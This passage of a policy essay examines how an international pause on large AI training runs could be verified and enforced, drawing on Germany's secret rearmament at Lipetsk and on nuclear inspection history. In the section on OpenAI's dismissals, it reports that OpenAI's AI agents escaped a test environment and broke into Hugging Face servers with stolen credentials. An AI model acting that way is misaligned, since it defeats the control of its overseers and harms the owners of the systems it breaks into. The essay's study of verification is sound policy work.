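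An underwater cluster might escape notice once installed. Building it would be much harder to hide, because it would need specialized shipyards and some of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships, which governments can track by satellite and radio transponder. Repair ships would probably be another sign. Surveying the seabed in the host country's waters would require that country's consent. Teague and colleagues think disguised or underground sites on land are a more likely way to break a treaty, so inspectors should prioritize those.

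### Power use and signals intelligence

Utility records can reveal a building that uses a large, steady amount of electricity day and night, whereas most offices and shops use much less at night. Inspectors would normally need the host country's help to get these records, and the records would not cover a site that generates its own power.

The records also produce many false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills have similarly steady demand. At about 1 MW, the possible sites include large hospitals and cold-storage warehouses. Power records are therefore most useful when combined with images. A plain building that draws 13 MW around the clock would be worth a visit, though neither its appearance nor its power use would prove much alone.

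Signals intelligence, the interception of communications, needs no consent but may reveal little about a training run. Chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training, but this traffic stays inside the data center, and what leaves the building is modest and irregular. Intelligence services might learn more from the messages of managers and suppliers, but how much of this they can collect is not publicly known.

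A government with secret evidence also has to persuade others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that intelligence is harder for third parties to verify than other evidence, and that collecting it is more adversarial. The British attaché who reported German-Soviet military work in early 1932 did not have to convince other countries, because his report was for his own government. Members of an AI agreement would need to decide how much evidence justifies an inspection and who may see it.

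Sensors near a suspected site can pick up vibrations, noise or electromagnetic signals. The sensors would be especially useful for an underground data center. But someone has to place them close by, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a whole country.

### Checks inside a data center

Inspectors on site could find out what the chips are doing, which images and power records don't show. But they need the host's consent and must know where to go, so inspections work best against misuse of a declared data center and are no use against an unknown one.

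Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle provide assurance without the others. Three are technical:

- Security features inside the chips could record traces of what they compute.
- Devices attached to the network could intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors could measure power and other physical signs, while inspectors rerun part of the declared work to see whether it matches.

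The other three layers are whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think states could use these with relatively little preparation, but that the technical layers need a lot of research before they could withstand a determined government. Features built into the chips could reveal the most, but both sides would have to trust whoever made the chips. Some external devices could be fitted to existing hardware.

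Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a data center's operator keeps a register of everything its chips have done, inspectors check it, and the operator shows that too little unexplained time remains for a forbidden run. The 10^26 FLOP run needs about 2.9 million chip-days (a chip-day is one day of work by one chip). A data center with 100,000 H100s has 36.5 million chip-days in a year, so inspectors would have to account for more than 92 percent of them to rule out such a run. To rule out a run at the MIRI limit, they would have to account for more than 99.9 percent, which would be very demanding. A low limit therefore also makes this kind of verification harder.

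One simpler option is for inspectors to require slow connections between groups of chips, since training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. If inspectors still can't tell what a data center is doing, Scher and colleagues propose switching it off and having inspectors confirm that it stays off. This needs political agreement but no new technology.

The draft also allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centers. Governments would probably insist on this, but it would give inspectors the least access to some of the places where a government could most easily hide its own training run.

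### Informants

An informant can reveal what satellite images can't show, such as who ordered a run, what it is for and when it will finish. Informants can report without the host government's permission, though they may need protection from that government. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective because these methods can be used to check many kinds of claims and have worked in other fields. Scher and colleagues add that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the AI research they would restrict, so interviewing many of them is practical.

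Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They call whistleblower programs simple and ready to use, but write that their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are. The effectiveness of interviews, they write, depends on how well the people interviewed can lie.

Hundreds of people worked at Lipetsk, and for years none of them is known to have exposed it. The 1926 leak came from a contractor who had lost money. A secret known to many people can leak, but only if someone has a reason to talk and somewhere to take the information.

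If a developer rented foreign chips remotely, many of the best-informed people would still live in the developer's own country. A member state could protect them under its own laws without asking the host country. Technicians at the foreign data center would be harder to protect, and they might know only that a customer was using many chips.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A recent dispute at OpenAI shows that a company's dealings with outside evaluators can go wrong even when it invited them in. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

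On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published an open letter on 8 October denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, and OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day.

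*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not explain exactly what the researchers had done.

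Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers also feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage their former colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. They urged the company to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors.

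Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules said. Both accounts may describe the same disclosures, since a company could consider something a breach of confidentiality that the employee considered part of the job. None of the three had reported a forbidden training run, so the case is only indirect evidence of what would happen to someone who did.

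Inviting an outside evaluator may not be enough to protect the staff who talk to it. An AI agreement would need to specify which information employees may give to inspectors and forbid employers from punishing them for giving it. Otherwise a company could object to how an employee passed on information without objecting to the inspection itself.

A government employee who revealed a hidden run could face prosecution, as the two *Weltbühne* journalists did in 1931. An agreement among states could forbid such prosecutions, but a government already breaking the training limit might break that promise too. Member states could also offer informants and their families a safe place to live.

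### Detection before a run ends

A limit on AI training has to be enforced earlier than a ban on tanks or aircraft. Germany's secret flying school at Lipetsk ran until 1933, so if inspectors had found it in 1928, the Allies could still have pressed Germany to close it five years early. But inspectors who find a data center the day after a training run ends may seize the chips and still miss the model, because someone may already have copied the weights to another country.

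Governments could have much more than 29 days to discover a newly built site. A site usually takes 18 to 30 months to go from first plans to operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The largest sites in Epoch's 2025 survey took between one and 3.6 years of construction to reach a gigawatt of power. Satellites and suppliers' records are most useful during construction, when the site's exterior is changing and its owner is buying equipment.

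The most dangerous case may be a known data center. Its operator would only need to switch from permitted work to a forbidden training run, and outside observers might see no change. Without continuous monitoring inside, only a quick report from someone who works there could provide a warning in time.

A smaller hidden site needs longer to train the same model, which gives informants and intelligence services more chances to find it. But this helps only with very large runs. A site with 10,000 H100s would need 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP but only three days to reach the MIRI limit. To enforce that limit, governments would have to find the chips before anyone started training.

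Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving large numbers of chips in existence would allow a short "breakout time", the time between a state deciding to break the agreement and creating a dangerous system. If states destroyed existing chips and the factories that make them, they think a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They prefer to keep the chips so people can keep using current AI, and are optimistic that monitoring and a strong will to enforce the agreement would be enough. That would require governments to respond quickly, which the Allies did not do even when they had good evidence.

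### Who would respond

The MIRI draft first requires the government that discovers a forbidden run to stop it and report it to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate. The run can resume only with the inspectorate's approval. If a company has broken the rules, an honest host government could stop the run quickly by sending police or cutting the power. The procedure would not work if the host itself had ordered the run.

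The inspectorate can order a pause in a permitted, monitored run when the model shows worrying abilities or behavior. Its director-general can also lower the training limit or the cluster size that requires monitoring when waiting would be a security risk. These changes take effect immediately but lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approves them. Under the draft, the council could also disable chips remotely if engineers developed a secure way to do so.

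Scher and colleagues also propose a procedure for settling disputes, to prevent unnecessary "protective actions". If a state continued to work toward superintelligence, the other members would themselves respond, first with diplomacy and sanctions, and then with disruption if those failed.

Sanctions could punish a host for a past run and discourage another, but they would rarely affect a government within 29 days. To stop a run already under way, members would need to persuade the host to cut the power or be ready to disrupt the data center. Once the developer had copied the model, even destroying the site would not be enough, because governments would also have to find the copies and control the chips that could run them. Scher and colleagues expect controls on the use of finished models to be more intrusive than controls on training, which is one reason they want to keep anyone from training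 dangerous models.

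## What small-scale secret work achieved, and what it could achieve during an AI pause

The German army left the Soviet Union in 1933 with very few weapons. Its main gains were designs, trained people and practical knowledge of how to use aircraft and tanks. These gave it latent capacity, meaning it could expand quickly once it stopped observing a limit.

Latent capacity takes longer to use than a stockpile of weapons, because it still needs factories, recruits and money. But it costs little, is hard to measure, and outlasts the base that produced it, whereas inspectors can count and destroy a stockpile, and its weapons go out of date. By 1932, according to Johnson, the army had plans to expand rapidly to 21 divisions, although the Treaty of Versailles allowed it only ten. Within two years of taking power, Hitler had tripled the army's size.

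### What the Germans brought back

War on the Rocks describes the nearly 1,000 Germans who lived at Lipetsk as the core of the air force that Germany announced in 1935. This somewhat overstates their numbers, since Speidel counts roughly 220 pilots and observers, who would have made up almost half of Germany's trained fliers in 1933 if all of them were still available. But a new air force needs instructors and squadron leaders before it needs large numbers of fliers, and hardly any other Germans had practiced air combat since 1918.

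Kama was connected to Hitler's tanks through the companies that sent engineers there. War on the Rocks writes that the designs Krupp, Daimler and M.A.N. tested at Kama led to the Panzers I through IV, which made up most of Germany's wartime tank production. It does not explain which features of each prototype went into which Panzer. The engineers probably learned a lot from building and repairing experimental tanks, even where the later models looked quite different.

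The three-man turret is a more specific example. Johnson writes that the Germans took it from the Soviet T-28, and that it greatly improved the rate of fire and the commander's control. In a smaller turret, the commander also has to load or aim the gun, but with a gunner and a loader beside him, he can watch the battlefield and direct the crew. War on the Rocks adds that the Germans borrowed the ideas of paratroopers and the dive bomber from the Soviet air force, but doesn't explain how.

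The gas trials were useful because they convinced army leaders that gas did not suit the mobile warfare they were planning, which freed money for other weapons.

War on the Rocks argues that Germany saved money by testing a few prototypes instead of equipping a whole force, and kept up with foreign technology at a fraction of what other countries spent.

### How much Hitler's rearmament depended on it

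Johnson makes a stronger claim in War on the Rocks than in his later paper. In the article, he writes that without the technical results of the partnership, Hitler "would have been unable to launch his wars of conquest". In the paper, he argues that the work gave Germany the prototypes, tactics and trained people it needed to start a new arms race. The later claim is easier to defend because it only describes what Germany had in 1933, while the earlier one also assumes that Germany could not have made up for the missing work in the six years before the war.

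Submarines are a partial test of whether Germany's secret work had to be done in the Soviet Union, since the Germans had no submarine base there in those years. They worked through a design office in the Netherlands and a shipyard in Spain, and still had new submarines in service in 1935. Secret work abroad clearly helped, but for submarines it did not have to be on Soviet territory. Aircraft and tanks were different. A Spanish yard could build one submarine as an ordinary order, but few neutral governments would have let a foreign air force practice bombing on their territory for eight years.

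Germany also prepared at home. The army's hidden aviation budget provided more than twice as much for training and other work in Germany as for Lipetsk, and civil aviation supplied both pilots and aircraft designs. Besides the Soviet work, War on the Rocks also credits industrial espionage and foreign business partners.

After 1933, money mattered far more to German rearmament than it had before. Germany's published budget for 1936 listed about 340 million marks of military spending, but a secret version listed over three billion, about 1,500 times the annual cost of Lipetsk. German airmen then gained combat experience in the Spanish Civil War. Barton Whaley estimated that 32 months there gave Germany more than 14,000 pilots with combat experience, but that figure is so high that it probably includes ground crew.

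To show that the Soviet work was decisive, a historian would have to estimate how much later Germany would have been ready if it had lacked only the Soviet bases. The historian would need to trace particular aircraft and tanks from Lipetsk and Kama to the models used in combat, compare those models with ones developed without either base, and estimate how quickly the companies could have learned the same lessons in Germany after 1933.

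The length of the delay matters because Germany was most vulnerable in the first years of open rearmament. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, the chief of France's General Staff told his government that the French army might be able to respond in about a year, with proper investment. He believed the German army was already the strongest in Europe. If German rearmament had been two years less advanced, he might have given different advice. Johnson's evidence makes it likely that the bases gave Germany a head start, but it does not establish how long it was.

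### German air power, underestimated and then exaggerated

Foreign governments found this capacity very hard to judge. For years, British analysts accepted low estimates of German air strength. After the Allied inspectors left in 1927, Germany built airfields in districts that foreign military attachés were unlikely to visit. In 1932 the defense ministry made its officer lists secret for the first time. The lists would have shown that Germany had more officers than the treaty allowed and enough trained pilots for a growing air force.

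After Hitler announced the air force in March 1935, he wanted it to look stronger than it was. The Germans repainted Ju 52 transport aircraft to look like new bombers and flew them in mass displays, alongside fighters that did not yet have suitable weapons. The Dornier Do 17 bomber that outpaced foreign fighters at air shows was a hand-built demonstration model, and the production version had smaller engines and was considerably slower.

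British estimates of German air power went from too low to too high within months. The American aviator Charles Lindbergh toured German aircraft factories, flew some of the planes, and told Allied officials that Germany could mass-produce superior designs and that military action against it would be foolhardy. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain took this assessment to the Munich conference in 1938, where Britain and France agreed to let Germany annex part of Czechoslovakia.

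War on the Rocks argues instead that Western leaders "vastly underestimated" Germany's technical abilities during the crises of the late 1930s. This is hard to reconcile with Munich, or with Johnson's later paper, in which British and French leaders feared that Hitler was ahead in an arms race. Both views could be right if the leaders underrated German designs but overrated the number of aircraft ready to fight. Latent capacity makes both mistakes more likely, because analysts can easily leave it out of their estimates while it is hidden, and a few impressive prototypes can later look like a finished force.

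### What researchers could learn below a training limit

During an AI pause, latent capacity would consist of better algorithms, better training data and people who know how to use them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more. These estimates are very uncertain, and relaxing some of their statistical assumptions could change some of them nearly tenfold.

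If the compute requirement fell threefold each year, then after a little over four years a training run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP could match a run a hundred times larger that used today's methods. If it fell tenfold each year, this would take two years.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested where these gains come from. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is slower than most estimates, but Patel and Han used only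 public methods and small runs.

One H100 chip, working at 40 percent of its top speed, could finish an experiment of this size, 10^19 FLOP, in about seven hours. A run at the MIRI draft's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP would be a thousand times larger, but 16 H100s, the most the draft leaves unmonitored, could finish it in about 18 days.

Small experiments have already improved large models. In a public contest called the nanoGPT speedrun, entrants use eight H100s to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible. One contribution was Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights that developers later used to train two large Chinese models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. By April 2026, the contest had credited four recent improvements to AI agents. Companies could keep using existing models during a pause, including for research. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub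 Pachocki, thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing.

Some improvements would be hard to find with small training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithms help little or even do harm in small runs but become more useful as compute grows. In his example, which uses invented numbers, mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the model for each word) makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. A researcher limited to small runs might see only the small gain and discard the design.

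Davidson is mainly interested in whether AI could improve its own software very rapidly without more chips. He thinks this effect matters little to that question, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. The effect could matter more under a pause that held training far below the size of today's largest runs. Lipetsk had a similar limitation. Its pilots could practice with two squadrons of nine aircraft, but they could not learn to direct an air fleet.

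Engineers would also lose the skills needed for very large training runs if nobody carried out such runs. They would probably lose them more slowly than pilots lose theirs, since they would still have to keep large data centers working to serve customers.

### OpenAI's faster progress in 2026

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed this record for the evaluator METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times faster. Perplexity therefore fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

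The figures do not separate larger training runs from better methods, so they do not show that a fixed compute limit would become outdated seven times faster. For this reason Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the same chart plotted against training compute. A compute limit would have prevented most of the improvement if it came mostly from larger runs, but companies could have made much of the same progress under the limit if it came mostly from better methods. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member, speaking personally, who thinks that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

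gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described the model it trained around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company then had enough spare compute to scale up several times in quick succession. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but thinks any other explanation should have to do better.

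If gw is right, the sevenfold figure describes a period of catching up and may not last. OpenAI would have spent two years collecting improvements that it could not fully use, and then released them together in a few months. The danger is that a pause might end the same way. Hitler's government needed years to turn prototypes into squadrons because it had to expand the factories first, but a developer with its chips already installed would need only one large training run. Such a run takes three or four months, according to outside estimates that gw mentions.

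The measurements are also open to question. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. He also points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older, so the measure missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

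Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indices have not sped up in the same way. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use longer outputs. The perplexity finding is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved unusually quickly in 2026, but poor evidence of how fast AI would improve under a compute limit.

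### Allowing research and still gaining time

A pause could deliberately allow small experiments, because safety researchers also need them and inspectors would struggle to enforce a ban on work that fits on 16 chips. Governments might accept that companies would learn something during the pause, as long as nobody trained a much more capable model.

Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI lets companies build up something they can use later. Companies that move chips from research to other uses can move them back, and companies that delay releasing their models hold more capable ones in reserve.

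Suppose a company would otherwise reach a dangerous capability in six months. Governments impose a one-year pause, but the company's research continues at full speed. When the pause ends, the company needs four months for a training run, so it reaches the capability in month 16, ten months later than it would have without the pause. But it goes straight from its old model to the dangerous one, so nobody can study the models that would have come in between.

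Raising the limit gradually would bring back those intermediate models. Larsen and colleagues mention this as one way to avoid a sudden jump, along with making the limit last. Either way, the unused research would have to stay secret. If someone leaked or stole it, a developer outside the pause that had enough chips could use it immediately.

Larsen and colleagues would therefore much prefer a pause that also restricted research on pretraining algorithms. For a one- or two-year pause, raising the limit gradually seems more practical, because inspectors would not have to police small experiments. A ten-year pause would be much harder to maintain without restrictions on research. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, the total gain would be almost 60,000-fold, though it is far from certain that this pace could continue without large training runs. To offset that gain, governments would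 have to cut the MIRI limit to about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could reach in half a day.

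## Whether the German case is good evidence about AI agreements

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) cite Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles as a reason for the United States to reject any agreement with China that limits AI. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at an American defense think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. Their argument has five premises.

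1. The United States would obey a limit, because American law enforces treaties at home.
2. China would accept the same limit and cheat, as Germany did under Versailles and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War.
3. China is behind in AI, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down.
4. Nobody could verify the limit, because inspectors cannot check or cap what AI development uses.
5. Known violations would go unpunished, as Germany's did.

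They conclude that the United States should deny China chips and develop its own AI as fast as possible.

### Obedient democracies and cheating rivals

Versailles is a poor example of one side obeying a limit while the other cheats, because its military limits applied only to Germany. The treaty left Britain and France free to build tanks and aircraft, and they fell behind in the 1930s because of their own budget decisions.

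Germany was also a parliamentary democracy for nearly all of Lipetsk's existence. Its courts did not make the army comply, and they imprisoned journalists who hinted at the violations. But democracy did help expose the work, through a company with a grievance, a foreign newspaper and an opposition deputy. China has no opposition parties or free press, so a similar program there might stay secret for longer. This difference supports Dodge and Hochberg's distrust of China better than their own comparison does.

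Dodge's institute, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), argues that Washington is reluctant to act on other countries' violations and keeps complying long after the others have stopped. The history of the INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, partly fits this description. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty but did not leave until 2019. But a country that complies with an agreement can still be unreliable if it may later leave. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably worry about American withdrawal as well as American cheating.

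Dodge and Hochberg cite China's record on trade agreements, the smuggling of chips, and a state-sponsored group's use of Anthropic's Claude to spy on about thirty targets as evidence of China's intentions. The trade record is the most relevant because it concerns promises China made. The smugglers broke American rules that China had never accepted. None of this evidence shows how China would treat an AI limit it had negotiated and thought useful.

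A treaty need not rely on China's good faith either. Scher and Thiergart assume that states might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. Likely cheating is therefore a reason to demand strong checks, and it would undermine an agreement only if those checks or the penalties failed.

The same is true of the claim that China would gain from a slowdown. If both countries really stopped, China would remain behind. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, therefore questions instead whether Beijing would pause at all while American companies held a lead.

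### Inspection and punishment

Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can write a legal brief and then help with a phishing campaign, with nothing for an inspector to see. They are right about the use of finished models, but a training pause applies earlier, when a developer needs many chips and a lot of electricity. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear arms inspectors could tell missile types apart by their neutron emissions, and finds no comparable way to detect that an AI system will cause harm. A compute limit does not require inspectors to predict harm.

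Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on tracking hardware. They want controls on cloud access and on chips already in circulation, which would require much of the information that treaty inspectors need. They could reply that export controls still slow China down if they miss some chips, whereas a low training limit might fail if inspectors missed only a few hundred. That is a serious objection to a low limit, but it doesn't show that no limit could be verified.

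Other governments knew of the German violations but lacked the will to act. The German case is therefore better evidence that enforcement can fail than that verification is impossible. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) makes the same objection to an AI pause, arguing that even with reliable detection, governments could not force a sufficiently powerful state to comply.

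The Allies got results in 1925 by keeping troops around Cologne, but nobody could enforce an AI treaty by occupying part of China. Their later failure therefore seems more likely to recur than their one success. Members of a mutual pause could instead respond to a violation by resuming training themselves. This would deter cheating only if they discovered it before the cheater had gained a large lead.

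### Five differences from Versailles

The two situations differ in ways that make an AI agreement look easier in some respects and harder in others.

- Imposed or negotiated: Towle (1997), in *Enforced Disarmament From the Napoleonic Campaigns to the Gulf War*, places the disarmament of Germany in a long series. Democracies have imposed some disarmament on their enemies after every major victory since 1815. A state that negotiates its own terms has less reason to resent them, which makes compliance likelier. It can also refuse inspections that a defeated state would have to accept. If the United States and China wrote an AI treaty and pressed everyone else to join, smaller states might see it much as Germany saw Versailles.
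- One limited party or several: mutual limits remove Germany's complaint that its neighbors remained armed. But they raise the reward for cheating. Germany's secret work could not quickly overtake armies that were free to grow, whereas a developer that kept training during a pause might overtake rivals that had stopped. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that whoever continues "could inherit the lead".
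- Attachés or satellites: modern governments would probably have noticed five new hangars at Lipetsk. This favors an AI agreement when the site is large and gives little help when it is small. Anthropic considers training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Better surveillance would also have done nothing about the Allies' failure to act after December 1926.
- Weapons or general-purpose chips: a tank has no civilian use, but an AI chip has many, so inspectors would find it harder to recognize a breach. The supply of chips partly offsets this, because it depends on far fewer companies than the supply of rifles or fertilizer did.
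- An army or a company: the Reichswehr had a state's courts, customs officers and diplomatic mail on its side. A company acting alone would have none of these, and its own government could search its offices. The German case is therefore weak evidence about what a company could hide from its government, and much better evidence about what a company and its government could hide together.

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* examines how two properties of a technology affect arms control: how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is embedded in the civilian economy. Missile silos are easy to inspect on both counts, and biotechnology is difficult on both. Large AI data centers fall somewhere in between, because they are conspicuous buildings but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and the armed forces.

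### What one failure can show

One case is enough to disprove a claim that something always happens. Lipetsk shows that a program involving hundreds of people can stay secret for more than a year or two, and that public exposure doesn't always bring a response.

The German case cannot show how often disarmament agreements fail. Suppose someone considered every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, then chose one agreement at random and found that it had failed. They could conclude only that the rate was between about 16 and 99 percent, with 95 percent probability. Versailles is even weaker evidence, because people choose it as an example knowing how badly it ended, and few writers look for agreements that everyone kept.

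A larger collection of agreements helps only if it records whether states cheated. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) covers 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021, nearly 40 percent of which had no oversight. That figure describes how states wrote their agreements, so it can't be converted into a rate of cheating. Violations are also least likely to be recorded when an agreement has no oversight.

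### The record of nuclear inspections

Nuclear weapons provide the most detailed comparison. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons after promising in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. Nonproliferation treaties bind roughly 185 states, all but ten of the world's total, so about 4 percent of them are known to have tried. None of the seven acquired a weapon while still a member, since North Korea withdrew several years before it succeeded.

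This is a much better record than Versailles, but 4 percent is too low an estimate for an AI agreement. Most of those 185 states probably never wanted nuclear weapons, so their compliance proves little. The leading AI powers very much want advanced AI, just as Germany wanted an army.

The IAEA inspectors' failures closely resemble Lipetsk. Under the original system, which began in the early 1970s, the IAEA mainly checked nuclear material at sites that governments had declared. No state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity from those sites. Instead, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret sites, which the inspectors missed. Iraq hid part of its program in buildings next to those the inspectors were visiting. In both periods, inspections worked well enough at the places inspectors could visit that governments moved the forbidden work elsewhere.

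Baker lists several explanations experts have given for this gap. Negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret sites, thought most countries lacked the skill to build them, and considered wider access politically impossible. The IAEA investigated secret facilities in four states, and in three it began mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) adds cases from other treaties, including the Soviet biological weapons program.

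| Violation | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's nuclear program | Iraq's defeat in the 1991 war | Stronger powers for inspectors |
| North Korea's plutonium | Inspectors' own findings and American tips | Failed diplomacy, withdrawal and a bomb |
| Iran's secret nuclear sites | Intelligence tips and a dissident group | Sanctions, then the 2015 deal |
| Syria's reactor | Intelligence tips, after Israel had bombed it | Little diplomacy, because of the civil war |
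| Soviet biological weapons | Defectors | American and British visits from 1991, arranged outside the treaty |
| Russia's banned missile | American intelligence | The United States left the INF Treaty |

Outsiders eventually discovered all six, which is expected because the list can include only known cases. The responses varied widely. Germany's escape from punishment was extreme, but weak or late enforcement is common. Governments also remain reluctant to use their strongest inspection powers. The chemical weapons treaty allows "challenge inspections" of suspected violators, but Baker and colleagues report that none has ever taken place. The League of Nations likewise never used its right to investigate Germany.

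RAND's *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* (2016), a dissertation by Brian Gordon, examines programs that fooled the United States. In 1991 American officials announced that air strikes had crippled Iraq's nuclear program, but the program was much larger and less damaged than they thought. South Africa revealed in 1993 that it had built several nuclear devices and taken them apart without the world noticing. In 1998 American officials learned of an Indian nuclear test from CNN.

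In all three cases, American officials knew that the country wanted nuclear weapons and might be able to build them, but misjudged its progress. British officers had a similar level of knowledge about German rearmament in 1930. Gordon chose cases that involved deception, so they cannot show how often deception works. Only Iraq was violating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since India never joined it and South Africa built its devices before joining.

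Governments responded to the failure in Iraq by strengthening the IAEA. Dozens of states accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. Baker knows of no major failure under the new system, though only Iran has seriously tested it. In Iran, inspectors took samples at three suspected sites and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. By contrast, the Allies withdrew their inspectors from Germany in 1927 after learning of violations that the inspectors could not have found.

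Dodge and Hochberg draw a gloomier lesson from nuclear history. The American "Atoms for Peace" program of the 1950s spread civilian technology and training, some of which ended up in weapons programs. Miller (2017) argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that this danger is overstated. A civilian program increases a state's technical ability, but it also makes a parallel weapons program easier to detect and sanctions more costly. A country whose AI industry depends on imported chips might face similar pressures.

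Baker is cautiously optimistic about verifying limits on large-scale training. He recommends developing inspection methods that protect secrets and starting with a limited system that states can expand, since the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. The nuclear record is weaker evidence about AI for two reasons. States may accept strict inspections mainly when they already intend to comply, so their intentions may explain some of the success. Inspectors also had decades to learn from their failures. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026.

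### Three warnings from arms control

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws a narrower lesson from the past. He imagines the United States and China continuing development but agreeing to declare every training run above a certain size, so that neither surprises the other. He calls the comparison with arms control "methodological, not strategic", meaning that it can help people think about inspection and secrecy but does not show that rivals in AI would want restraint. Daley gives three warnings, and the German record supports them to very different degrees.

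He begins with a problem he takes from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), that access which reassures one side also exposes the other's secrets. To check a training run, an inspector might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same facts would reveal how quickly the country could expand its computing and where its bottlenecks were.

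Germany provides only limited evidence that states resist inspections for fear of exposing secrets. Its liaison officers mostly obstructed the Control Commission to conceal violations. When naval inspectors asked for a firm's drawings of submarine conning towers, they were refused, but the refusal could have protected a commercial design, concealed a breach, or both. The clearest loss of secrets happened at the Soviet bases, where the hosts copied German equipment, but the hosts were partners in the violation rather than inspectors. The Cold War offers better evidence, because the Soviet Union rejected inspections in the first nuclear arms limitation talks for fear of espionage.

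Daley also warns that better monitoring makes spying easier. The data used to detect a forbidden training run could also reveal how often a laboratory conducts experiments or how reliable its chips are. A government also has to consider what future AI could extract from records a rival has stored. It may therefore release less data, which leaves the rival less certain and prompts it to ask for more.

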